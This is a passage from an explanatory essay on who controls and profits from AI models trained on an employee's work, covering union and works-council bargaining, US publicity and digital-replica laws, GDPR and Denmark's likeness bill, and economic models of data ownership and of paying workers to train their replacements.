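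None of this helps the analyst unless a union represents her. Few American bank employees have one, and if she supervises other staff, US labour law may exclude her from the group a union can bargain for. The actors' definition of a replica covers only voice and likeness, but a union's contract with the bank could define a replica as any model trained to reproduce how a member works, without new legislation. Some recent statutes on replicas recognise union representation as a safeguard.

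### Works councils

German employees can elect a works council whether or not they belong to a union. The council represents everyone at a workplace except senior executives. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, so a platform that reads an analyst's emails and logs every correction she makes would almost certainly be covered.

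If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council therefore can't block a model for ever, but it can stop the bank from turning one on before negotiating. It might insist that the platform doesn't read private messages, or that managers can't question someone's model about her performance. In 2024, however, a Hamburg labour court held that a council couldn't stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer had no access to the data. Councils also generally can't negotiate wages, which German law leaves to unions.

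An analyst in Frankfurt could have a council negotiate how the bank uses her model and a union negotiate what the bank pays, without either necessarily having to ask her.

### Who decides about one person's model

Suppose another lender offers a large fee to rent all forty models, and the analysts vote 31 to 9 to accept. The analyst is one of the nine. If she then applies for a job at that lender, her own model may already be doing it. The trustees may have acted properly, since they must follow the trust deed and be fair to the members as a whole. An American union also bargains for everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against the contract.

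This outcome is hard to justify for a model that writes as her and carries her name. Her best claim to control it comes from her identity, which her colleagues don't share. They have a much better claim to a say over pay, because if she accepts a low price, the bank can use her model to do their work, and they lose bargaining power without having agreed to anything.

Leaving everything to individual consent would also be a mistake, because one person's agreement affects everyone else's work. SAG-AFTRA limits what background actors can agree to for this reason. Even if an actor consents to a replica, the producer can't use it to avoid hiring the number of human background actors that the contract requires.

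The sensible arrangement is to require both the group's terms and the individual's consent:

| Decision | The group | The analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Sets a minimum and the rule for dividing shared income | Can negotiate more, but not accept less |
| Amount of work | Limits how much the models may do and sets minimum staffing | Can set a lower limit for her own model |
| Making a model of her | Sets the standard terms | Can refuse |
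| New uses, including after she leaves | Can prohibit some for everyone | Must consent to each one |
| A model blended from many people | Approves or rejects it | Can keep her records out before training, and have them removed at the next retraining |

Her veto is weaker in the last row because a stronger one would let any member destroy a model that thirty-nine others wanted to keep. This compromise is reasonable only if the blended model doesn't imitate her recognisably. If colleagues can ask it to answer as she would, the rules for an individual model should apply.

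Actors already work under much of this system. Their union sets minimum pay, stars negotiate more, and each performer can refuse a particular use. But this veto is weakest when an actor is being hired. SAG-AFTRA tells members that producers can make scanning a condition of a job if they say so openly. An actor who refuses one film can look for another, but an analyst who refuses may lose a permanent job. The bank would therefore have to promise not to dismiss or demote anyone for refusing, and the group would have to negotiate a limit on how many new jobs can require a model. Without that limit, the bank could respect every refusal by its current staff but hire only people who had already agreed.

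## Does publicity law protect how a person works, or only name, face and voice?

A union can negotiate as broad a definition of a replica as the bank will accept. An analyst without a union has to rely on general law. The closest fit is the right of publicity, which protects the signs by which other people recognise someone. It clearly covers a cloned voice, but almost entirely excludes a model with another name that assesses loans as she would. European data protection law comes closer to covering the model itself.

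### What a claimant has to prove

In the United States, publicity rights come from state law, either statutes or court decisions. California has both. Its courts ask whether the defendant used the claimant's identity, gained an advantage from it "commercially or otherwise", lacked consent, and caused harm. Its statute is narrower, covering knowing use of a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or to advertise or sell something. It sets minimum damages of $750.

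States disagree about what counts as identity and about how long heirs can enforce the right:

| State | What counts as identity | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|
| California | By statute, name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. The courts' own rule is broader | 70 years |
| New York | Name, portrait, picture and voice | 40 years, for performers and others whose identity had commercial value |
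| Tennessee | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, real or simulated | 10 years, then for as long as someone keeps using the right commercially |
| Illinois | Any attribute that identifies the person to an ordinary viewer or listener | 50 years |
| Indiana | The usual list, plus distinctive appearance, gestures and mannerisms | 100 years |

Indiana's list comes closest to describing how someone behaves, but the gestures and mannerisms on it are things an audience can see. The Illinois definition could in principle include a distinctive way of writing, but the analyst would still have to show that an ordinary reader could tell a memo was hers.

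The analyst wouldn't have to be famous to bring a claim. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), users sued Facebook for showing their names and pictures to their friends in adverts for things they had "liked". A federal judge in California let the claim go ahead, reasoning that a friend's endorsement has commercial value even if the friend isn't famous. The analyst's name has similar value inside the bank, where colleagues trust a memo more because she signed it.

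The requirement of commercial use is a bigger obstacle. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade, and Illinois requires a public use. A bank that puts her name on an internal memo isn't obviously using it to sell anything. She would do better under the California courts' rule, where the bank's advantage from using her name doesn't have to be commercial.

### How far courts have stretched identity

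The federal appeals court that covers California extended legal protection of identity well beyond names and photographs in two decisions. The first was *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had licensed the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. The court held that a company commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product, and a jury awarded Midler $400,000.

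The agency's right to use the song didn't give it a right to imitate Midler, so the bank's copyright in the analyst's memos needn't give it a right to imitate her. But Midler's voice was famous, and the advert depended on people recognising it.

In *White v. Samsung* (1992), Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sued over a Samsung advert that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's letter board. The court agreed with Samsung that the robot wasn't her "likeness" under the California statute, but it let her sue under the state's judge-made publicity law because the details together left little doubt about whom Samsung meant. A jury awarded her $403,000.

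White's case is a weaker precedent for the analyst than it seems. Samsung's robot was shown doing White's job, but it was there to sell video recorders by making viewers think of her, not to replace her on the programme. If the programme had replaced her with a plain machine that turned letters, nobody would have recognised White in it, and the court's reasoning would have given her no claim.

Some judges thought even the actual decision went too far. Arthur Alarcón, who dissented in part, objected that only the set in the advert pointed to White in particular, and the set belonged to the show. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Alex Kozinski warned that the ruling gave celebrities a right over anything that reminded the public of them. Both objections are stronger against a right over a way of assessing loans, because much of any analyst's method comes from her teachers, her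 colleagues and the bank's manuals.

A dispute about video games was closer to the case of an AI model of someone's work. Electronic Arts left players' names out of its college football games, but it gave Arizona State's quarterback Sam Keller's jersey number, height, weight, home state, throwing hand and style of play. In 2013 the same appeals court allowed Keller's claim to continue. Electronic Arts relied on free speech and didn't dispute that it had used his identity, so the court didn't have to decide whether style of play would have been enough without the jersey number.

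The best authority for protecting work as such is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), the only publicity case the US Supreme Court has decided. A television station filmed a human cannonball's entire fifteen-second act at an Ohio fair and showed it on the news. The court held that free speech didn't stop Ohio from making the station pay, because showing the whole act threatened the performer's ability to earn a living from it. The analyst could argue that a model that does her whole job threatens her living in the same way. But the station broadcast Zacchini's own performance, and the ruling didn't stop other people from performing similar acts. The model writes new memos, so it is more like another performer than like the station.

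### Free speech

The First Amendment protects most uses of real people in news, biography, fiction, commentary and parody. For other expressive works, California's courts ask whether the artist transformed the person's likeness into something new. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges failed this test. Electronic Arts failed it too, because its game showed Keller doing what he was known for.

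The law gives more protection to the use of facts about someone's work. In 2007 another federal appeals court let a fantasy baseball company use players' names and statistics without a licence, because the information was already public. By that reasoning, a newspaper could publish how often the analyst's recommendations were right.

These limits would rarely help a bank that uses a model to write credit memos, but they matter more as an argument against extending publicity law to style or judgement. An analyst who has worked beside her for three years may approach loans exactly as she does, and a novelist may imitate another writer's prose. A general right over how a person thinks or writes would give her a claim against the analyst and the imitated writer a claim against the novelist.

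### Replica laws that apply to work

Since 2024, American legislators have passed or proposed narrower rules about digital replicas. Four of them bear on employment.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts | Consent and licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2602 | In force since 1 January 2025 | Contract terms that let a replica do work the person would have done in person | A vague term fails if the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it |
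| New York's digital replica contract law | In force since 1 January 2025 | The same kind of contract term | Nearly the same test |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since 1 July 2024 | Unauthorised use of a name, photograph, likeness or voice, and tools made mainly for unauthorised copying | The person can sell the right or license it for any period |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | Not law | Public use of unauthorised replicas, and products made mainly to produce them | Signed licences of up to ten years. No sale during the person's life |

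The California and New York laws apply to contracts for "personal or professional services", so they cover a bank analyst as well as an actor. Both address a replica that takes the place of work someone would otherwise have done in person, which is the analyst's worry. But both define the replica by voice or likeness, so a model that only writes memos doesn't meet either definition. California requires the replica to be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person, and New York requires it to be so close to the original that a layperson couldn't readily tell them apart.

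The protection is also narrow. A California contract term is unenforceable only if three conditions all hold: it allows the replica to replace the person's work, it fails to describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had no lawyer or union negotiating the replica terms. A bank can therefore comply by describing the uses more specifically. "The bank may use a synthetic version of the employee's voice to answer internal calls about loans" would probably be specific enough, even if the analyst had no lawyer or union and no real choice.

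Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) went further than other states' laws by making the suppliers of some tools liable. If a platform's main product is software for cloning people's voices without permission, the people cloned can sue the platform as well as its customers. A platform that clones only the writing of consenting staff faces little risk under this provision.

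The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill, would give everyone in the country a right over replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A licence would need the person's signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, though a union agreement that addresses replicas could set different terms. After a licence ended, the company could keep using existing authorised recordings in the ways the licence had allowed, but it would need a new licence to make new replicas.

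The bill targets replicas that someone displays or makes available to the public. If the bank used the analyst's cloned voice only on internal calls, it would probably not be liable, even if she objected. She would have a better case if the bank used the voice to phone borrowers. She would also have to show that the bank knew she hadn't authorised the use, or had deliberately avoided finding out.

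The bill has support in Congress but has not become law. It has been introduced four times in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

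Opponents of the bill worry about what websites would take down. In *Tell Congress*, for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) calls it another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. The bill exempts news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody, but it also protects websites from liability if they remove material promptly after a complaint, so a website that can't tell whether a video is satire has a reason to remove it. This objection has little to do with employers, who could comply by getting a signature.

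In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" among the bill's effects. But the bill defines replicas by voice and visual likeness, so a state could probably still pass a law on models that produce only text.

### What European data protection law reaches

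The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers much more than likeness. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his thought processes and judgement. It added that the examiner's comments on the script related to the examiner as well as the candidate. A credit memo is similar, since it records one person's assessment of someone else's finances. So the analyst has a good argument that her memos contain data about her, even where every sentence is about a borrower.

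It's less clear whether her rights extend from the memos to a model trained on them. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights don't store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their rights over the model's inputs and outputs, but not over its weights. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said instead that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the weights or obtaining it by questioning the model is insignificant.

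The Board's opinion gives a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic that person's voice as an example of a model that can't be anonymous. An adapter trained to answer as the analyst would is close to that example, though it imitates her writing, not her voice, and the Board didn't discuss such a case. The persona prompt is much easier to classify because it describes her in plain words.

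The Board said a regulator may order a company that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or, where necessary, the model itself. The analyst can also object to the processing. If the bank's legal ground is its own legitimate interests, it must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh her interests. A bank could probably show such reasons for keeping loan records, but it would find this harder for a model of someone who has left, unless it could explain why a search tool wouldn't be enough.

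Data protection law can therefore apply to a trained model, but it gives her something closer to a right to refuse than to ownership. It sets no fee for using the model, and the GDPR doesn't protect the dead, although member states may add their own rules.

### Denmark's likeness bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 that would stop people sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The planned start date had already slipped from 31 March 2026, given in *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025), to 1 July, given in a later draft reported by IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service.

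The Danish government chose to put the right in the Copyright Act. The European Parliament's research service describes a draft under which anyone making an imitation available would need the consent of the person imitated, and protection would last for 50 years after that person's death (EPRS, 2026). The change would also give people a clearer legal basis under the EU's Digital Services Act for demanding that online platforms remove imitations. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that satire, parody and social criticism would remain legal unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others.

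*Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) describes the bill's proposed section as covering imitations of physical traits, which don't include a person's judgement about a shipyard's cash flow. The political agreement behind the bill, published by the Danish culture ministry (Kulturministeriet), used the phrase "personal characteristics", which included voice and appearance and might have also covered someone's way of writing.

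The bill also regulates only sharing, so it doesn't cover a trained model or the data used to train it. A company could train a model of a Danish employee's voice and use it internally without breaking the new rule, although the GDPR might forbid this. The bill comes close to protecting a person's work only for performers, whom it also protects against realistic imitations of their performances.

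### Selling or licensing an identity

Placing the right in copyright law has drawn criticism. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called it the wrong legal framework, and in October 2025 the Danish parliament's culture committee asked the minister to respond to him (Kulturudvalget, *Spørgsmål 26*, 2025). European law has traditionally treated voice and image as part of someone's personality. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that turning them into intellectual property makes them potentially transferable.

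American courts made publicity rights transferable from the start. In *Haelan v. Topps* (1953), two chewing-gum companies fought over pictures of baseball players, and the court held that a player could grant one company an exclusive right to use his picture, which that company could enforce against the other. A company will pay a player more for his picture if its competitors can't use it for free.

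In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that making the right transferable was a serious mistake because people can lose control of their own identity. The new owner could decide where a person's name and face appear, and could even stop that person from using them. Young performers and student athletes are especially at risk because they often sign whatever contract they are offered. Creditors may also seek the right. After winning damages from O. J. Simpson over Ron Goldman's death, Goldman's family asked a court to give them Simpson's publicity rights, but the judge refused.

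Digital replicas make this warning more serious because a company that owns an actor's publicity rights no longer needs her to turn up to film something new. Other workers face the risk too. Tennessee's statute makes the right freely assignable, so a bank in Nashville could ask every new analyst to permanently transfer the rights in her name and voice.

The usual reply is that the law can let people license their identity without letting them transfer ownership of it. The NO FAKES bill is meant to do this. A living person couldn't assign the right at all. The version the committee approved would also prevent them from losing it through bankruptcy, a lien or a court order, which the version introduced in May would not. Together with the ten-year limit on licences, these rules address much of Rothman's warning about permanent loss.

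It doesn't answer the part about control. A ten-year licence can be exclusive, and the bill doesn't tie it to the job. An analyst who signed one in her first week and resigned after two years would have eight years left, during which the bank could use her voice and her next employer couldn't. The bill wouldn't require her to have had a lawyer when she signed. A limit tied to employment, like the rule the Shenzhen judge applied to the advertising video, would suit her much better.

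Heirs would have more freedom than the person had, because the U.S. Senate bill would let them sell the right outright. The right would last for ten years after the person's death. Heirs could renew it every five years, for up to 70 years in total, if they showed that someone had used her voice or likeness publicly, with authorisation, in the previous two years. That would give a family a reason to keep a dead relative's replica at work. A singer's heirs could instead sell her old recordings, which would also count as use, but a credit analyst's heirs would have no such recordings to sell.

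### Three versions of the analyst's model

Suppose the analyst has resigned and the bank keeps running one of three versions of her model. The first phones colleagues and borrowers in her cloned voice and appears as her on video calls. The second writes memos signed with her name. The third writes the same memos under the name "Credit Assistant". The table covers the case where she hasn't agreed to any of this.

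| Rule | Name, face and voice | Writing under her name | Anonymous judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State publicity law | Strong claim, especially over calls to borrowers | A claim over the name, if the use counts as commercial | No claim unless people recognise her |
| California and New York contract laws | Can defeat a vague replica clause | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| NO FAKES bill | Would cover public uses | Wouldn't apply | Wouldn't apply |
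| GDPR | Applies to the data and very probably the model | Applies to the data and probably the model | Applies while the holder can identify her |
| Danish bill | Would cover shared imitations of face and voice | Wouldn't apply | Wouldn't apply |

She is well protected against the first version, even though few people know her voice. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under the state's publicity statute against a company that had allegedly cloned their voices and sold them under invented names. Neither actor was a celebrity like Midler. When a clone is made from someone's own recordings, there is also much less room to dispute whether the resemblance was deliberate.

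She has much less protection against the second version, because text is neither a voice nor a visual likeness. She still has a claim over her name. If the memos reach investors or borrowers, she may also have a claim under federal trademark law, which forbids misleading people about who has approved a product or service. But the bank can avoid both claims by deleting her signature.

With the third version, American publicity law protects her only if people can still tell whose model it is. If "Credit Assistant" refers to "my 2023 memo on the shipyard", or the whole department calls it by her first name, she can compare herself to the quarterback whose name was missing from the game. But the bank can weaken her case by removing those clues or blending her adapter with others.

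European law protects the analyst better because it doesn't depend on whether an audience would recognise her. The GDPR still applies to the bank because the bank knows whose memos it used. In a 2025 case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that a person's opinions are personal data, but that data stripped of names may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the author. So if the bank rents the model to another lender, the analyst might have rights against the bank but none against the lender.

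A legislature could cover the third version without creating a general right over style. The California and New York laws already regulate contracts under which a replica does work that a person would otherwise have done in person. Legislators could extend the definition of a replica to include a model trained on one identifiable employee's work data to do that employee's job. The rule would restrict only what employers can demand from the people they hire, so it wouldn't affect the analyst who learned beside her or the novelist who imitates another's prose.

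## Does owning your own data protect your pay?

Suppose a law went much further than any of these and gave the analyst ownership of her work data, so that the bank had to buy it from her before training a model on it. Her pay would still depend on how many colleagues could sell the bank similar data. Economists have started to model this problem and disagree about what happens to wages.

### What people do when they learn that AI can copy them

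Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, economists at Harvard and MIT, tested whether people share less once they know that AI can learn from them. For the March 2026 version of their paper, they recruited 971 participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Half, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including their survey answers. The other half watched a similar video without this explanation. The researchers then offered each person a $10 bonus for the right to use the survey data they had already provided. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who had seen the explanation refused, compared with 25% of the others. The first group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

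With about 485 people in each half, a gap of 16 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance.

The $10 was real money, and AI can imitate the work of answering surveys, so the refusals are evidence of behaviour as well as opinion. But a Prolific participant who refuses loses $10 and doesn't have to explain herself to a manager, while the analyst might damage her next performance review. The analyst may also have a stronger reason to refuse, because she would be protecting her career rather than a sideline. The experiment also can't separate fear of losing income from discomfort about privacy, since the video could cause both. It shows that information changes people's willingness to sell their data, but it doesn't estimate how many bank employees would hold back what they know.

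An earlier draft, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), asked 1,039 full-time workers in the United States about their main jobs. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had never recorded. The video about training data raised an index of unwillingness to share such knowledge by 35%. The index covered five requests, such as documenting their work in detail or handing over work-related messages from personal accounts. These answers were only statements of intent, though. The video also had no statistically significant effect on a second index, which measured whether people would work more slowly, less well or more secretively if their employer monitored them.

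The 2025 draft also asked participants to let the researchers train AI on their survey answers, without offering a bonus. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3%. Refusal was far more common in the March version even though it paid $10, so people's willingness to share their data seems to depend heavily on how the researchers ask.

Workers who want to hold something back rarely have to refuse outright. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) cites the 2026 version of the survey, in which 91% of workers named at least one way to limit what their employer records about their work. Most often, they said they would talk off the record or write less detailed documentation.

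Most participants who had seen the explanation supported owning their own data (about 70% according to the 2025 draft's text, 64% according to a chart in it). Only 46% supported owning the data jointly with colleagues, and the same share supported a ban on using work data to develop AI. But joint ownership does better in the paper's economic model.

### Employer, individual and joint ownership

In this model, one firm employs several workers over two periods. In the first, each worker decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. Hiding knowledge takes effort and lowers her output. The firm trains an AI on the recordings. In the second period, the firm renegotiates each worker's pay, and by then the AI can do some of her job even if she leaves.

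Suppose a worker produces θ, the AI produces α in her job without her, and she gets a share γ of whatever the firm gains by employing her. If the firm owns the data, her second-period wage is:

w = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

Suppose a worker produces 10 and her wage is half of what the firm gains by employing her. Without AI, she earns 5. Once an AI can produce 6 without her, the firm gains only 4 by employing her, and her wage falls to 2.

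Workers who see this coming have a reason to hide what they know. If they can do so without penalty and the AI never does better than a worker, nobody reveals anything in the first period. The firm then loses that period's output and gets no useful AI, and everyone is worse off than if the technology didn't exist. A worker has less reason to hide her knowledge if her colleagues have already taught the AI most of what it needs, because withholding it barely weakens the AI.

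If each worker owns her data, she no longer has a reason to hide what she knows. If she and the firm can't agree in the second period, the firm loses her data as well as her labour, so anything she revealed earlier makes her more valuable. This solves the firm's problem of workers hiding knowledge, but it may not raise her pay. Suppose three workers know the same things, and an AI trained on any one of them is as good as an AI trained on all three. The firm can then drop one worker's data without making the AI worse, so it has no reason to pay for her data, and her wage is still 2.

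Cullen and colleagues prove that when three or more identical workers have interchangeable data, individual ownership of that data leaves each worse off than if there were no AI. This is true even if the workers have all the bargaining power. In the example, each would then earn 4, compared with 10 without AI.

Under joint ownership, the workers bargain as a single party, and if they reach no agreement, the firm gets neither their labour nor their data. The table applies the model to three identical workers with interchangeable data. Each produces 10, hides nothing and gets half the gain from an agreement.

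| Who owns the data | Second-period pay if the AI alone produces 6 in each job | If it produces 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 5 | 5 |
| The employer | 2 | 0 |
| Each worker | 2 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 5 | 7 |

Bargaining together over wages isn't enough if the employer keeps the data. Suppose the three workers form a union and the AI produces 6 in each job. During a strike the firm still produces 18, compared with 30 when everyone works, so an agreement is worth 12 to it. The union gets half of that, or 2 for each worker, the same as they would have earned separately. A union therefore needs control over the data, or at least a rule like the actors' ban on using replicas during a strike.

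The case for joint ownership relies on some generous assumptions. The model leaves out disputes within the union, though Cullen and colleagues expect these to be a serious problem when some members' data is worth much more than others'. In the model, workers also can't leave for another employer. If another lender would pay the analyst 4, the bank would have to match that or lose her.

The assumption most likely to fail is that AI produces nothing without the workers' data, because general models can already do part of an analyst's job without learning from anyone at the bank. Suppose such a model produces 5 in each job by itself and 14 with the workers' data. An agreement with the union is then worth only 9 per job to the firm. Each worker gets half of that, or 4.5, which is less than the 5 she earned before AI. Joint ownership still pays her more than individual ownership, under which she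 gets nothing, but it no longer guarantees that workers gain from AI.

### Selling separately or together

Leaving wages aside, workers can get a higher price for their data by selling it together. Suppose an AI is worth 10 to the bank if it trains on both the analyst's data and a colleague's, and 8 if it trains on either one alone. When the bank negotiates with the analyst, it expects to have her colleague's data anyway, so hers adds only 2. If she and the bank split that gain equally, she gets 1. Her colleague gets 1 by the same reasoning, so the two workers get 2 in total by selling separately. If they sell together, the bank has to choose between an AI worth 10 and no AI, so an equal split with the bank gives them 5 in total.

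The calculation leaves out the effect on wages. Once the bank has the AI, it may pay both of them less, and the 1 that each receives may not make up for the loss.

Now suppose that an AI trained on only one of them is worth 3, perhaps because one knows shipping, the other knows property, and most of the bank's large borrowers do business in both. Each person's data then adds 7 to the AI's value. Separate sales bring 3.5 each, or 7 in total, while a joint sale still brings 5. Separate sales pay better whenever an AI trained on one person is worth less than half as much as an AI trained on both. With forty analysts, separate sales pay better only if each person's data adds, on average, more than a fortieth of the total value.

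Cullen and colleagues rule out this second case by assuming that having one worker's data never makes a colleague's more useful to the firm. The risk in that case is that each seller can block the whole project. If each demanded 80% of what her data added, the bank would owe 11.2 for an AI worth 10, so it wouldn't buy.

A person with rare knowledge can earn more by selling her data separately, even when her colleagues lose by it. Suppose an AI is worth 10 with data from both an analyst and her colleague, 8 with only hers and 3 with only his. Her data adds 7 and his adds 2. If sellers receive half of the value their data adds, she gets 3.5 and he gets 1 when they sell separately. Together they would get 5, but an equal split would give her only 2.5, so she should refuse it. Since separate sales bring only 4.5 in total, a joint sale that paid her 3.7 and him 1.3 would make both of them better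 off. A data trust or union that wants to keep its most valuable members may therefore have to pay them more than an equal share.

It's hard to know in advance whose knowledge is rare in this sense. In The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor describes an experiment by the investment firm Bridgewater. General models were right only about half the time when they searched news and financial documents for information relevant to investment decisions, and better prompts didn't help. Bridgewater used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller model, which reached about 85% accuracy. The experts were worth a lot as a group. To learn what one expert was worth, Bridgewater would have had to train the model again without that person and measure how far the accuracy fell. If it fell by half a percentage point, the expert would have little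 to sell alone.

The analyst could use the same test before deciding whether to join her colleagues, as could anyone considering Skellett's rental model, which is a form of separate sale. Her bank might compare two versions of the shared adapter, one trained with her memos and one without, on fifty old loan files. If she is the only person who understands shipyards, the versions may differ on just three of the fifty, so the test should weigh those loans by value rather than number.

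Even a union of all the analysts at one bank can't control the whole supply of training data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that already pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. If enough credit analysts elsewhere sell what they know, the bank can train a decent model without its own forty. People who can see this competition may also ask for less. In the 2025 draft, Cullen and colleagues asked participants what they would charge for a 100-minute survey to train an AI version of themselves. Those who had seen the video about training data asked for $13 more than the others. When the researchers added that they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the difference shrank to $4. The researchers treat these results as only suggestive, and the $13 difference wasn't statistically significant.

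### Paying someone to train a replacement

The bank may already have her memos, but it needs her help with whatever she never wrote down. Joshua Gans and Peter Landry, economists at the University of Toronto, study a case in which a firm owns the AI and needs a worker to train it, but the worker loses her job once the training succeeds.

The argument starts from a well-known 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a firm can't watch its workers all the time. It pays them more than they could get elsewhere so that they have something to lose if it catches them shirking. Suppose the analyst values the effort she saves by doing nothing for a day at $100, and the bank has a 2% chance of catching her that day. The threat of dismissal works only if the job is worth at least $5,000 more to her than her best alternative, because 2% of $5,000 is $100. Economists call this difference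 her rent.

Now suppose that her work also trains a model. Each day that she cooperates, there is a 0.5% chance that the bank completes the training and her job ends. If she shirks, she avoids that risk but faces a 2% risk of dismissal. Shirking therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points to her daily risk of losing the job, so her rent has to rise to about $6,667 to keep her working. This higher rent is why Gans and Landry find that a worker can gain from training her replacement, as long as the firm still employs her.

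She also has a subtler option, which they call obstruction. She writes memos as well as ever but discusses difficult cases by phone and corrects the model's drafts without explaining why. This takes the same effort and produces the same work, but the model learns nothing. If the bank has a 0.3% chance each day of noticing, she is more likely to lose her job by cooperating than by obstructing, so she obstructs. The bank can prevent this by slowing the training until the daily chance of completion is also 0.3%. This raises the expected time to finish from 200 days to about 333.

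In this model, a system that learns slowly can create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because she is also building something valuable for the firm. If the system learns quickly, the firm may decide that the higher wage isn't worth paying and hire nobody. The job then disappears, and the system never learns to do it because it has no one to learn from.

Gans and Landry propose paying a bonus when the training is complete. In the example, the bank would promise the analyst $5,000, the same as her rent without AI. She would lose nothing by finishing the training, because the bonus would match the $5,000 by which her job beats her alternative, so the bank wouldn't need to raise her wage or slow the training. But the bonus also removes her gain from AI. It compensates her for losing the job and gives her no share of the model's later earnings, so she should prefer the higher wage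 if she can get it.

The bank would find it hard to promise the bonus credibly because it saves money by denying that her cooperation completed the model. It could call the model experimental for years while using it every day, dismiss her a week before the final test, or attribute the model's success to the other thirty-nine analysts. A better contract would define completion by a test that an outsider could run and hold the money in escrow. It would also pay her if the bank dismissed her without cause or used the model for real loans before it passed the test. These terms would make the promise more believable, but nobody has shown that they work. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* that Gans and Landry's paper is theoretical and doesn't compare real bonus schemes.

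### Tasks that people are willing to train a model to do

Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, consider a worker who chooses how much to train her own twin before her employer offers her a contract. The employer can see whether the work turned out well but not how hard she tried, so he must reward good work enough to make her effort worthwhile.

If effort costs her c, good work results with probability π₁ when she works with the twin, and with probability π₀ when the twin works alone, the reward and her expected gain are:

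reward = c / (π₁ − π₀)

gain = c × π₀ / (π₁ − π₀)

Suppose effort costs her 10, and the chance of a good memo is 80% if she works on it and 40% if she doesn't. The reward for a good memo is 25, so she expects to be paid 20 and is 10 better off after subtracting the cost of her effort. She then trains the twin, and the chances rise to 85% and 60%. The manager now finds it harder to tell from a good memo whether she worked on it, so he has to offer 40. She expects to be paid 34 and is 24 better off.

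But training may also make the work easier, which lets the manager pay her less. If her cost of effort falls from 10 to 4, the reward is only 16 and her gain is 9.6, slightly less than before she trained the twin.

Wu and Sundararajan conclude that workers are most willing to train a twin when its output is easy to verify and hard to edit. Output is easy to verify if the manager can judge and use it without the worker, which lets the twin's results alone improve faster than the results the twin and worker produce together. Output is hard to edit if the worker can't improve it without a lot of effort. Their examples are software maintenance and art.

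The worker can train the twin too much, though. Suppose a good memo is worth 100 more to the bank than a bad one. Before the training, the bank expects 60 from employing her, after paying her, and 40 from using the twin alone. After the training, with her cost of effort still at 10, the bank expects 51 with her and 60 without her, so it lets her go. If a good memo were worth 200 more, the bank would expect 136 with her and 120 without her after the same training, and she would keep her job. People who do low-stakes work are therefore at more risk. A worker who thinks ahead stops training the twin before it is good enough to replace her, while a short-sighted one trains it as much as she can and may lose her job. A worker is safer if the twin goes out of date quickly without her, as a credit model might when interest rates change.

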